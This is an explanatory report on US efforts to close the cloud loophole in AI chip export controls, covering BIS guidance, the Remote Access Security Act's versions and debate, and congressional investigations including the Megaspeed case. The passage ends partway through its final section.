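# Congressional efforts to close the cloud loophole in US AI chip export controls

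## Why renting a controlled chip was not treated as an export

The United States uses its export control laws to keep advanced artificial intelligence chips out of China. For years those laws did not clearly cover Chinese companies that paid to use chips over the internet while the chips stayed in data centres outside China. Using a chip or other controlled item over a network from another location is usually called remote access. Renting chips this way usually broke no rule, and critics call this gap in the law the cloud loophole. Since 2024 members of Congress have tried to close it, chiefly through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. The Commerce Department issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, without waiting for a new statute.

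### A law about movement

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS decides which items need a licence, for which destinations and users, and can penalise those who go ahead without one.

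Whether renting a chip counts as an export depends largely on a few definitions at the start of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person also counts as an export, even inside the United States, because the person can take the knowledge abroad. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

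ECRA grants power along the same lines. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, the president controls the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, as well as what US persons do anywhere in the world in relation to a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Because a service is not an item, a US company that sells one comes under ECRA mainly through that list. Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, had already pointed out the mismatch under the older law, noting that privacy and security rules concern who has access to data, whereas "export control primarily addresses movement".

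On 7 October 2022, BIS placed new controls on advanced computing chips and computers containing them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It strengthened the controls in October 2023, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as tiered by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. The surviving controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US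 arms embargo, including China.

### What BIS told the cloud companies

BIS settled its view of cloud computing long before AI chips became a concern. In an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009, a written reply based on one inquirer's particular facts, BIS (2009) considered companies that sold computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on pools of connected machines, and the inquirer said the sellers could not see which application a customer was running.

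BIS reasoned from the definitions that a company selling computing time is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The company was instead providing a service, which is not subject to the EAR. There was no export to screen, so the company had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

If a customer abroad used a US server to produce controlled technical data and then downloaded it, the data had plainly crossed a border. BIS said the provider was still not the exporter, because the customer received the main benefit of sending the data. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a foreign customer could not be the exporter either. Unless the provider had agreed to act as the customer's agent, the data could apparently leave the country without anyone being its exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach*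 (2011) described the agency's logic as "a bit at odds" with normal thinking about exports.

BIS nevertheless built on it in two further opinions, both listed in DeButts (2014). In January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network, again because the provider is not the exporter. The second opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with software that customers use on a US server without downloading it. BIS wrote that the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, so the software is not exported, though technology may be.

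A June 2016 regulation dealt with customers who store their own controlled files in the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that, under this regulation, sending or storing unclassified technology or source code is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a set standard and the owner does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The export happens later, when the owner gives a foreign person the password or key.

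BIS did sometimes treat access as decisive for information, where having access is more or less the same as having the thing itself. An engineer in Shenzhen who can open a chip design has the design. Hardware is different, because a customer who runs a program on a distant processor gets the results but not the processor. That difference probably seemed harmless in 2009. The 2022 controls made it matter, because a Chinese lab wants an advanced AI chip for its computation, which it can get without having the chip. According to Latham & Watkins, the controls stopped countries of concern from receiving the chips but generally did not stop them from using the chips remotely.

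This position was less firm in law than fifteen years of repetition might suggest. The opinions answered specific questions from providers, and Latham & Watkins stress that BIS never meant them as comprehensive rules for the cloud. Under ECRA, an export "includes" shipment and transmission, and the word "includes" does not obviously exclude everything else. But Congress wrote ECRA's definitions in 2018, when the cloud opinions were already public, and did not mention access. Companies relied on the position. According to Wise (2026), of the law firm Crowell & Moring, the industry's understanding that cloud computing is not an export goes back nearly twenty years.

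### What stayed under control

Under BIS's 2009 opinion, a provider was still exporting if it sent a customer software subject to the EAR, or if it provided non-public manuals, instructions or technical help that taught the customer how to use the system. The software most customers needed was publicly available and therefore fell outside the EAR.

The limits on US persons also applied, even though the service was outside the EAR. Under the regulations of the time, a US person needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain listed countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. But a provider that cannot see what its customers run, and has no duty to ask who they are, will not often have such knowledge. BIS also warned that the Treasury Department might require a separate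 licence under its sanctions for services to some countries or persons.

The hardware remained an item wherever it was located. Shipping a server to a foreign data centre was an export, so BIS could attach conditions to the shipment, and it had done so. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines "either physically or computationally". This rule on remote access was in force in 2009, but BIS declined to apply it to clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

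### The May 2025 statement

BIS returned to the subject on 13 May 2025 with BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as an update to its earlier opinions. This time it addressed AI directly. Access to advanced chips for training AI models, it determined, could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It then named activities that "may" need a licence:

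- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company with its headquarters in one of those places;
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already holds, with the same knowledge about the new use;
- support or services by a US person, with knowledge that they may assist such training.

Under the sentence introducing the list, a licence is required only when there is knowledge that the AI model itself will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose. Without that condition, the list would cover nearly every large training run for a Chinese customer. BIS was applying its existing "catch-all" end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for, whatever the item is. These controls did not cover a Malaysian data centre training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer.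 The statement was also about training, so a Chinese company that rented chips only to run a finished model was not its main target.

BIS did warn companies not to "self-blind", or avoid learning facts that would create a duty to get a licence. It also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of parties subject to special licence requirements, for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rules. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* expected the agency to use the guidance to bring cases under the "high probability" part of the legal definition of knowledge, which would make ignorance a weaker defence.

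That changed the legal risk and probably made some providers more careful, but it did not create a general licence requirement for rentals. Wise wrote in January 2026 that BIS still did not regard cloud services as exports, and the law firm Wiley describes the law up to November 2026 the same way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### One server, four arrangements

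Before November 2026, export controls applied as follows to a single server full of advanced AI chips if nobody involved knew of any military or weapons use.

**(a) The owner ships it to Shanghai.** This needed a licence, because sending the server from the United States to China is an export and the chip controls covered it. Had the server gone to Malaysia first, shipping it from there to Shanghai would have been a reexport, which would also have needed a licence.

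**(b) The owner ships the server to a Chinese-headquartered firm's data centre in Malaysia.** This also needed a licence, because the firm was headquartered in China. If the server was already in Malaysia and a local company sold it to the Chinese firm, the sale was an in-country transfer and needed a licence too.

**(c) A Malaysian firm owns it and rents it to a Chinese lab.** Ordinarily, neither the chip's export to Malaysia nor the rental needed a licence. Malaysia was not yet among the destinations for which BIS enforced a licence requirement on these chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) later added it. The AI Diffusion Rule had formally covered the whole world since January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. The rental needed no licence because it was a service.

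**(d) The server is in Virginia and its owner rents it to the same lab.** The rental needed no licence. The server never moves, so it is not exported, and BIS had said in 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR. However, the owner, as a US person, would have needed a licence to knowingly help with the prohibited uses.

In (b) and (c), the machine may be in the same industrial park and do the same calculations for the same people in Beijing, and only its owner is different.

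The answer in case (c) is the least certain of the four. BIS's 2009 reasoning suggests that a long lease of a whole server is not an in-country transfer, since the Chinese lab receives a service and the Malaysian firm keeps the machine. In May 2025, BIS raised the possibility of such transfers only alongside knowledge of a military or weapons purpose. But one could argue that the lease makes the lab the server's new end user, and so amounts to a transfer. BIS may also now take a stricter view of past arrangements. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely.

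### Smuggling, model use and copying

People debating Chinese access to American AI often confuse remote access with other activities that the law treats differently, such as smuggling. Smugglers move the chips themselves to a forbidden buyer without a licence, often through a third country. This is already illegal under the existing definition of "export", but it is hard to catch. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* lists BIS's May 2025 guidance on the diversion of chips to China as a separate document from the agency's statement on cloud providers. A rack of chips in Malaysia with Chinese users could be evidence of smuggling or remote access, depending on who owns it and how it got there.

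A person in China who uses a finished model through its interface sets a distant chip to work, as someone renting a chip remotely does. But the renter decides what runs on the chip, and can use it to train a model and keep that model. A user of another company's chatbot gets answers from a model whose owner still controls both the model and the chip. The closest official guidance is the 2014 opinion that letting customers use software without downloading it is not an export of the software. The AI Diffusion Rule did control the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the restrictions on weights as the first of their kind. But they applied to the movement of weights, which a chatbot's user never receives, and BIS has since rescinded them.

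In distillation, a developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains a new model to imitate the answers. Text crosses the border, but no chips or weights from the original model do. BIS's cloud opinions and its 2025 statement do not discuss the practice. Distillation can overlap with remote access, because the imitator needs chips for its own training and may well rent them. But a licence requirement for the rental would restrict only the computing, and the imitator could go on collecting answers.

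## What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it on 12 January 2026, would let BIS require licences for remote access, as it already can for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for renting a chip even if the chip stays in place. The bill would not itself impose any licence requirement; BIS would first have to write regulations, for which the bill sets no deadline.

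### The definition, part by part

The House text defines remote access as a foreign person accessing an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection from a location other than the item's own. The access must be at least negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must have determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

ECRA defines "foreign person" broadly, as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, and any company that is neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. The term therefore covers a Danish hospital as well as a laboratory in Beijing. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person, although its engineers in Beijing are. The text before the House named no country, but during the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access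 Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which is the wording of the Senate's version.

The bill covers an equally wide range of items. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS generally reads the bill's phrase to mean everything subject to the EAR: all items in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere, and some foreign-made items with enough American content or technology. This includes ordinary office computers as well as AI chips.

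The bill's definition of remote access would cover any network connection. Baker McKenzie expects it to reach both infrastructure services, where a customer rents raw computing power, and software services, where the customer uses a finished program on someone else's machine. The user would not have to be abroad, so a foreign person in the next building would qualify.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025) that the bill reassures innocent companies that they will not be liable if someone hacks them. The state-of-mind wording ("purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent") is poorly suited to that aim, because it describes the foreign person's access, and a hacker breaks in on purpose. A hacked company's better defence is probably that it never provided the access. For criminal cases, the bill keeps ECRA's existing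 standard, which requires a wilful violation, so negligence would matter only for civil penalties.

The Secretary's finding is part of the definition of "remote access", so without one BIS cannot require a license for it. But the "could pose" standard is easy to meet, and the bill does not specify whether one finding could cover every use of a whole class of chips or whether the Secretary would have to consider particular uses. It also does not require the Secretary to publish the evidence.

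### Licences, penalties and reports to Congress

Most of the remaining text inserts "remote access" beside "in-country transfer" throughout ECRA. The most important insertion in the House-passed text would give the president authority to control foreign persons' remote access to any item under US jurisdiction. Another would extend the licensing procedure to remote access. In the penalty section, an order barring a violator from exporting could also bar it from using items remotely or providing remote use to others. The enforcement section would cover items accessed remotely as well as items shipped.

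Several of these insertions add "including the provision thereof", which would cover the cloud provider as well as its customer. Baker McKenzie concludes that BIS could bring cases against both American and foreign parties. That matters for rentals in Malaysia or Singapore, where both parties to the contract may be foreign.

The bill also requires the Secretary to keep two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, "fully and currently informed" of any remote-access regulations the department expects to issue. The Secretary must explain the security risk, how the regulation addresses it and how it may affect the US economy, in a classified setting if necessary. The bill states that the Secretary does not need the committees' approval to use the power.

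The Remote Access Security Act would leave BIS to decide which items, users and uses need a licence and how to judge applications, and BIS could lawfully decide to do nothing. Supporters have nevertheless often described the bill as a ban. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote it, said of its 2024 version that once it became law "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) similarly described the measure as prohibiting foreign entities from remote access without a licence. Gabe Amo, who managed the 2026 debate for the Democrats, said that the bill "demands that the administration act to protect our interests", though it contains no such requirement.

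FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish advocacy group, argues that to close the loophole, cloud providers must also check who their customers are. The House text does not require these checks, though BIS might require them by regulation.

### How the wording changed

Lawler introduced the first version, H.R. 8152, on 29 April 2024, as POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* records. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by unanimous consent on 16 May, according to Open States. Two weeks later Lawler drafted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024), defined remote access in two parts. The first covered any foreign person's access through a network to any item under US jurisdiction, and the second covered "any other form of access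 specified in regulations promulgated by the Secretary". Neither part required a finding of risk, so the Secretary could have extended the definition at will, even to access that involved no network.

By September 2024 H.R. 8152 was much narrower. It applied only to items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology, and only to uses that "may pose a serious risk". Its examples were training AI models that could automate cyberattacks, evade human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction; accessing a quantum computer that could enable cyberattacks; and accessing hacking tools. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, told the House that members had used feedback from the Biden administration to "appropriately scope the bill".

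In April 2025 Lawler introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) as H.R. 2683, returning to the broad definition in his defence-bill amendment, including the clause on other forms of access. Two days later, on 9 April, he offered a substitute in committee that he said addressed Democrats' concerns. Meeks said he had secured a requirement for a national security justification, as in the version the House passed in 2024, and the duty to consult Congress. Lawler said BIS had helped with the drafting.

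The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 2 September 2025, was Lawler's next attempt to attach the measure to the defence bill, and it no longer included the clause on other forms of access. No member at the markup explained why, but the clause would have fitted badly with Meeks's change because the Secretary could have used it to define new kinds of access without finding any risk.

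Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a narrower Senate bill, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025 with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. Also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), it resembles the 2024 House text but adds limits on the users, services and locations it covers.

| | May 2024 amendment, and H.R. 2683 as introduced | H.R. 8152 as passed, September 2024 | S. 3519, December 2025 | H.R. 2683 as passed, January 2026 |
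|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Any foreign person |
| Item | Anything under US jurisdiction | Commerce Control List | Commerce Control List | Anything under US jurisdiction |
| Connection | Any network, or any other form the Secretary specifies | Any network | Cloud infrastructure services only | Any network |
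| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the US and away from the item | Anywhere away from the item |
| Risk | No finding needed | Use "may pose" a serious risk | Secretary finds that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk | Secretary finds that use "could pose" a serious risk |
| Duty to inform Congress | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry | None | None | After ten years | None |

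The 2026 House bill is narrower than Lawler's first drafts but broader than the bill the House passed in 2024. It no longer includes examples of dangerous uses, and it is no longer limited to listed items.

### Four hard cases

Both chambers had in mind the case of a Chinese lab renting a cluster in Malaysia. The lab is a foreign person deliberately using a network to reach American-designed chips in another country. Under the House text, the rental could need a licence once the Secretary made the finding and BIS wrote a rule.

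The Senate text would probably cover it too, since the lab is Chinese and is renting infrastructure. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) uses almost the same example. But the Secretary would have to find that use of the chips "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which seems to call for evidence of harm or danger already seen. A lab might also fall outside the bill if it trained its model on the same chips through a managed "platform" service, where the provider runs the underlying machines. The Senate bill borrows its definition of infrastructure services from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which treats platform services as a separate category.

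Suppose a student from India at a US university logs in from a dormitory to a cluster across campus. On its face, the House definition covers this, because a foreign person is using a network to reach an item in another location. The deemed-export rules can limit the technology and source code that the university releases to the student, but not the student's use of the machines. BIS could extend controls to that use, though it would presumably leave most students alone. The Senate definition does not cover the student, both because India is not a listed country and because the student is in the United States. A Chinese student who kept using the cluster from China over the summer would be a closer case, and the answer might depend on whether the cluster counts as a cloud infrastructure service.

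**A multinational's engineer works abroad.** Latham & Watkins give the example of an engineer in Brazil who accesses software and data held in Germany. If the engineer is Brazilian and the software is American, the House definition could apply even if the engineer works for the US company that owns the software. An American engineer in Brazil would not be a foreign person, but a Brazilian subsidiary that employed them would be. If BIS wrote its rule broadly, multinationals could therefore need licences for internal logins. The Senate bill would not apply to Brazil, but it would cover any entity located in China, including an American company's Shanghai subsidiary.

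**Someone abroad queries a chatbot.** This case is the least clear under the House text. The user gets an answer from a distant chip but controls neither the chip nor the model. The 2024 House bill covered access "to use the functions of the item", which describes a chatbot user fairly well. The 2026 bill uses only the word "access". Baker McKenzie's view that the bill can cover software services suggests that BIS could regulate chatbots if the Secretary made the finding. The Senate bill excludes chatbots more clearly because they are not infrastructure services.

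### The case made in the House

The sponsors' main argument was consistency. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Baumgartner argued that if the government can prohibit exporting a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. Lawler called the loophole the weakest link in the export control system.

Democrats also cited the Trump administration's record in arguing for the bill. Amo said that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had taken steps against remote access, and that President Trump had rescinded it without replacing it. He presented the bill as a message to Trump to do more. This argument is slightly odd because the bill leaves everything to the administration's discretion, but it helps explain why every Democrat who voted supported the bill.

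The argument from consistency is limited because a rented chip may be less dangerous than a sold one. A provider can, at least in principle, cut off a renter, whereas a buyer keeps the chip. The sponsors did not discuss this difference. They treated military and intelligence uses as the main concern, and for those uses a few months of computing may matter more than who owns the hardware afterwards.

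The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 (Congressional Record, 2026) under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). They included Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Lauren Boebert.

None of the 22 opponents spoke in the debate. Four of them (Scott Perry, Tim Burchett, Keith Self and Sheri Biggs) sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had approved the bill by 51 to 0 in April 2025. The committee's printed roster has 52 names, so at least three of the four must have voted for the bill then. It is unclear why they changed their minds. Some opponents may have disliked giving an agency new power over commerce, but that is a guess.

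### Breadth, discretion and cost

No member argued against the bill on the floor in either year, so the concerns about it have come mostly from lawyers advising companies and from the limits the senators wrote into their own version.

The most obvious concern is the bill's breadth. Latham & Watkins warn that the authority covers a wide range of technologies beyond the AI chips that prompted the bill, and that it could substantially expand the EAR's scope. The bill's text limits that authority through the Secretary's finding, which Baker McKenzie think may leave some cloud services untouched. ECRA also already gives BIS similarly broad power over physical exports, yet most exports need no licence, so the new power need not lead to a broad rule.

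That reply depends on trusting BIS, which would have broad discretion. The House bill gives the Secretary little guidance about what counts as a serious risk, and ECRA already exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Huizenga presented the discretion as a strength because it gives "all administrations" the flexibility to respond to China. A company deciding whether to build a data centre may instead see uncertainty, since a later Secretary could extend the controls without a new vote in Congress. The Senate's list of countries and ten-year expiry would reduce that uncertainty. Its list of dangerous uses would reduce it less, because the words "such as" make the entries only examples.

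The cost to cloud companies is harder to judge. Latham & Watkins advise companies to review their contracts, screen customers, track who is using their systems and plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024) gives the only official figure, $8 million in federal spending through 2029 for the 2024 version, but it excludes the industry's costs. Foreign customers with no connection to China might also hesitate to rely on American providers if a licence requirement could be imposed later.

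McCormick and Wyden seem to have taken the concern about competitiveness seriously. Their bill would require the Secretary to tell Congress how each planned regulation might affect the competitiveness of the US cloud industry. It would also require a public report within a year on protecting privacy, keeping compliance costs down and deciding licence applications faster, with a public roundtable for industry. Wyden's response to the concern was that keeping advanced chips from China and Russia is itself key to American economic competitiveness. That may be right for the most advanced chips, but it is a weaker defence of a bill whose text also covers office software.

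Judging by the texts, the Senate version sensibly limits which users and locations it covers, because it excludes a Danish hospital or a student in a dormitory but still covers a Chinese lab. Its limit to infrastructure services is riskier because it gives providers a reason to relabel what they sell.

### The Senate and the defence bill

The House passed H.R. 8152 by voice vote on 9 September 2024, as part of a package of China bills led by Speaker Mike Johnson (Akin, *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, 2024). The bill went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it stalled, and it expired with that Congress. The same committee received S. 3519 in December 2025 and H.R. 2683, which the House had also passed, in January 2026. Baker McKenzie thought the measure too minor to get ordinary floor time in the Senate, but suggested that it might pass by unanimous consent,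 which any one senator can block.

Lawler's alternative was to attach the measure to the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. He drafted remote-access amendments to that bill in May 2024 and September 2025, but neither became law. The third, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 17 June, repeated two provisions the House had approved in January, the definition and the duty to inform Congress, but left out the Senate bill's limits on users, items and services.

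## What the China Select Committee and other lawmakers found and proposed

The case for the Remote Access Security Act depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on rented American chips and what they do with them. The House Select Committee on China, or China Select Committee, is one of the main sources of evidence in Congress. Chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, it investigates and makes recommendations but does not send bills to the floor. Much of its work concerns chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle, and that work supports a law on remote access only indirectly.

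### The committee's letters and reports

In April 2025 the committee published a report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The report concluded that the government should strengthen export controls but also prepare for them to fail, according to CyberScoop.

In its letter of 18 July 2025 to the Commerce Department, the committee objected to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to Chinese companies. It argued that H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's R1 model, and that Chinese companies were breaching BIS's rules by building supercomputers with them. It cited Tencent, which had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, and inferred that the project "almost certainly" needed a cluster big enough to fall under the rules.

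In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025 about the more powerful H200, Moolenaar argued that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, drives progress in AI. He also cited a 10 December report that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips.

Moolenaar wrote to Brian Stone, interim director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), on 20 January 2026, eight days after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. His letter was mainly about remote access. The NSF funds ACCESS, a programme that lets researchers use American supercomputers. The committee's summary, *Letter to the National Science Foundation on Chinese Access to U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), lists Chinese institutions that held approved login credentials, including the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with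 close ties to the defence industry.

The credentials are documented, and the committee inferred from them that Chinese institutions might be using export-controlled chips, such as Nvidia's H100, without a licence. However, a login does not show that its holder ran anything on an H100. Nextgov's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that ACCESS "may be enabling" Chinese entities to get around export controls. Moolenaar asked NSF for records of the resources it had granted to Chinese entities, which suggests that the committee did not yet know how much they had used.

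He also asked NSF to immediately revoke the credentials of listed Chinese institutions and review eligibility. The committee has not posted a reply with the letter. NSF funds the programme, so it could presumably do both without a new law. The case is therefore clearer evidence of a gap in oversight than of a need for the Remote Access Security Act.

The committee wrote to Lutnick again eight days later, on 28 January 2026. It used Nvidia's own records to argue that the company had helped DeepSeek reach "frontier" performance on export-controlled chips. It relied on research by two think tanks for its claims about the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek, but neither point was about renting chips.

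On 16 April 2026 the committee released an investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, and held a hearing on it. The investigation's main findings were that China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment, lawfully bought large volumes of advanced chips, smuggled restricted ones and extracted capabilities from American models by fraud. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* gives estimates of illegally obtained chips ranging from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Such a wide range gives Congress little idea of how much computing power smugglers supply, and it does not cover rented computing power.

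### Renting, owning and smuggling

The evidence that Chinese companies rent these chips comes mostly from the press. According to 3DTested's *U.S. House passes bill*, several outlets reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies were using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest, through the cloud loophole. The infrastructure company Introl gives the most specific figure. Citing an earlier source, it reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Introl also mentions a $1.2 billion deal by Tencent. It calls the chips "banned" but describes the rentals as lawful.

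INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 Blackwells is enough for serious AI work, but it is small by American standards. Kyle Chan, a researcher who gave written testimony for the April hearing, said that American data centres were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The cluster would be about one per cent the size of a site with 200,000 chips.

Some Chinese companies have instead owned chips abroad through subsidiaries. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said it would enforce its licence requirement on advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer was elsewhere. BIS said the requirement dated from 2023. According to Aaj News' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, the Commerce Department had created an opening in May 2025 by declining to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because Commerce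 had already imposed the requirement on it by letter.

In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argued that the guidance admitted a failure of enforcement and that American companies might have sold an unknown number of chips to these subsidiaries for over a year. It also noted that the guidance let the subsidiaries keep running chips they had already bought. Any such sales would be a failure to enforce hardware controls, and stopping them would not have required a law on renting chips.

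In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports. The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Kratsios said this broke export rules and that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models. Buying the servers required a licence, but renting them from a Thai company ordinarily did not, so the accusation is stronger if Moonshot owned the machines it was using. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*.

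Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, instead called 7Road a government-owned cloud company in a letter to Lutnick of 13 October 2025 (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). Citing a published investigation, Cotton wrote that billions of dollars' worth of American chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he treated the case as one of diversion to China.

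American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. BIS agents and local police inspected Megaspeed in Singapore that month, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) describes a separate one in Singapore.

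Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Lawmakers pressed Commerce harder in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, with restrictions in the meantime. On 23 November Commerce moved to list Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

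BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had happened. One of the seven companies, Apex, is a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

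Public discussion of Megaspeed tends to run together three possible kinds of conduct:

- **Smuggling.** If Megaspeed sent chips on to China without a licence, it broke the law.
- **Hidden ownership.** If its ultimate parent was in China, sales to it needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Investigators have looked at its ownership as well as at smuggling.
- **Running chips for Chinese customers.** Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in the state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba. The New York Times reported this, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

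The arrangement with Alibaba would probably have been lawful before November 2026 if it was an ordinary rental and Megaspeed had obtained the chips properly. This is the only part of the case that clearly supports regulating remote access. The Entity List is also an awkward tool for regulating such access, because a listing restricts what other companies may send to Megaspeed but not whom Megaspeed may serve with chips it already has.

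### Would licensing keep computing power from Chinese labs?

In arguing for controls on remote access, the committee assumes that Chinese labs depend on rented American chips, that this computing power helps China's military or its most advanced AI work, and that a licence requirement would keep the labs from getting it.

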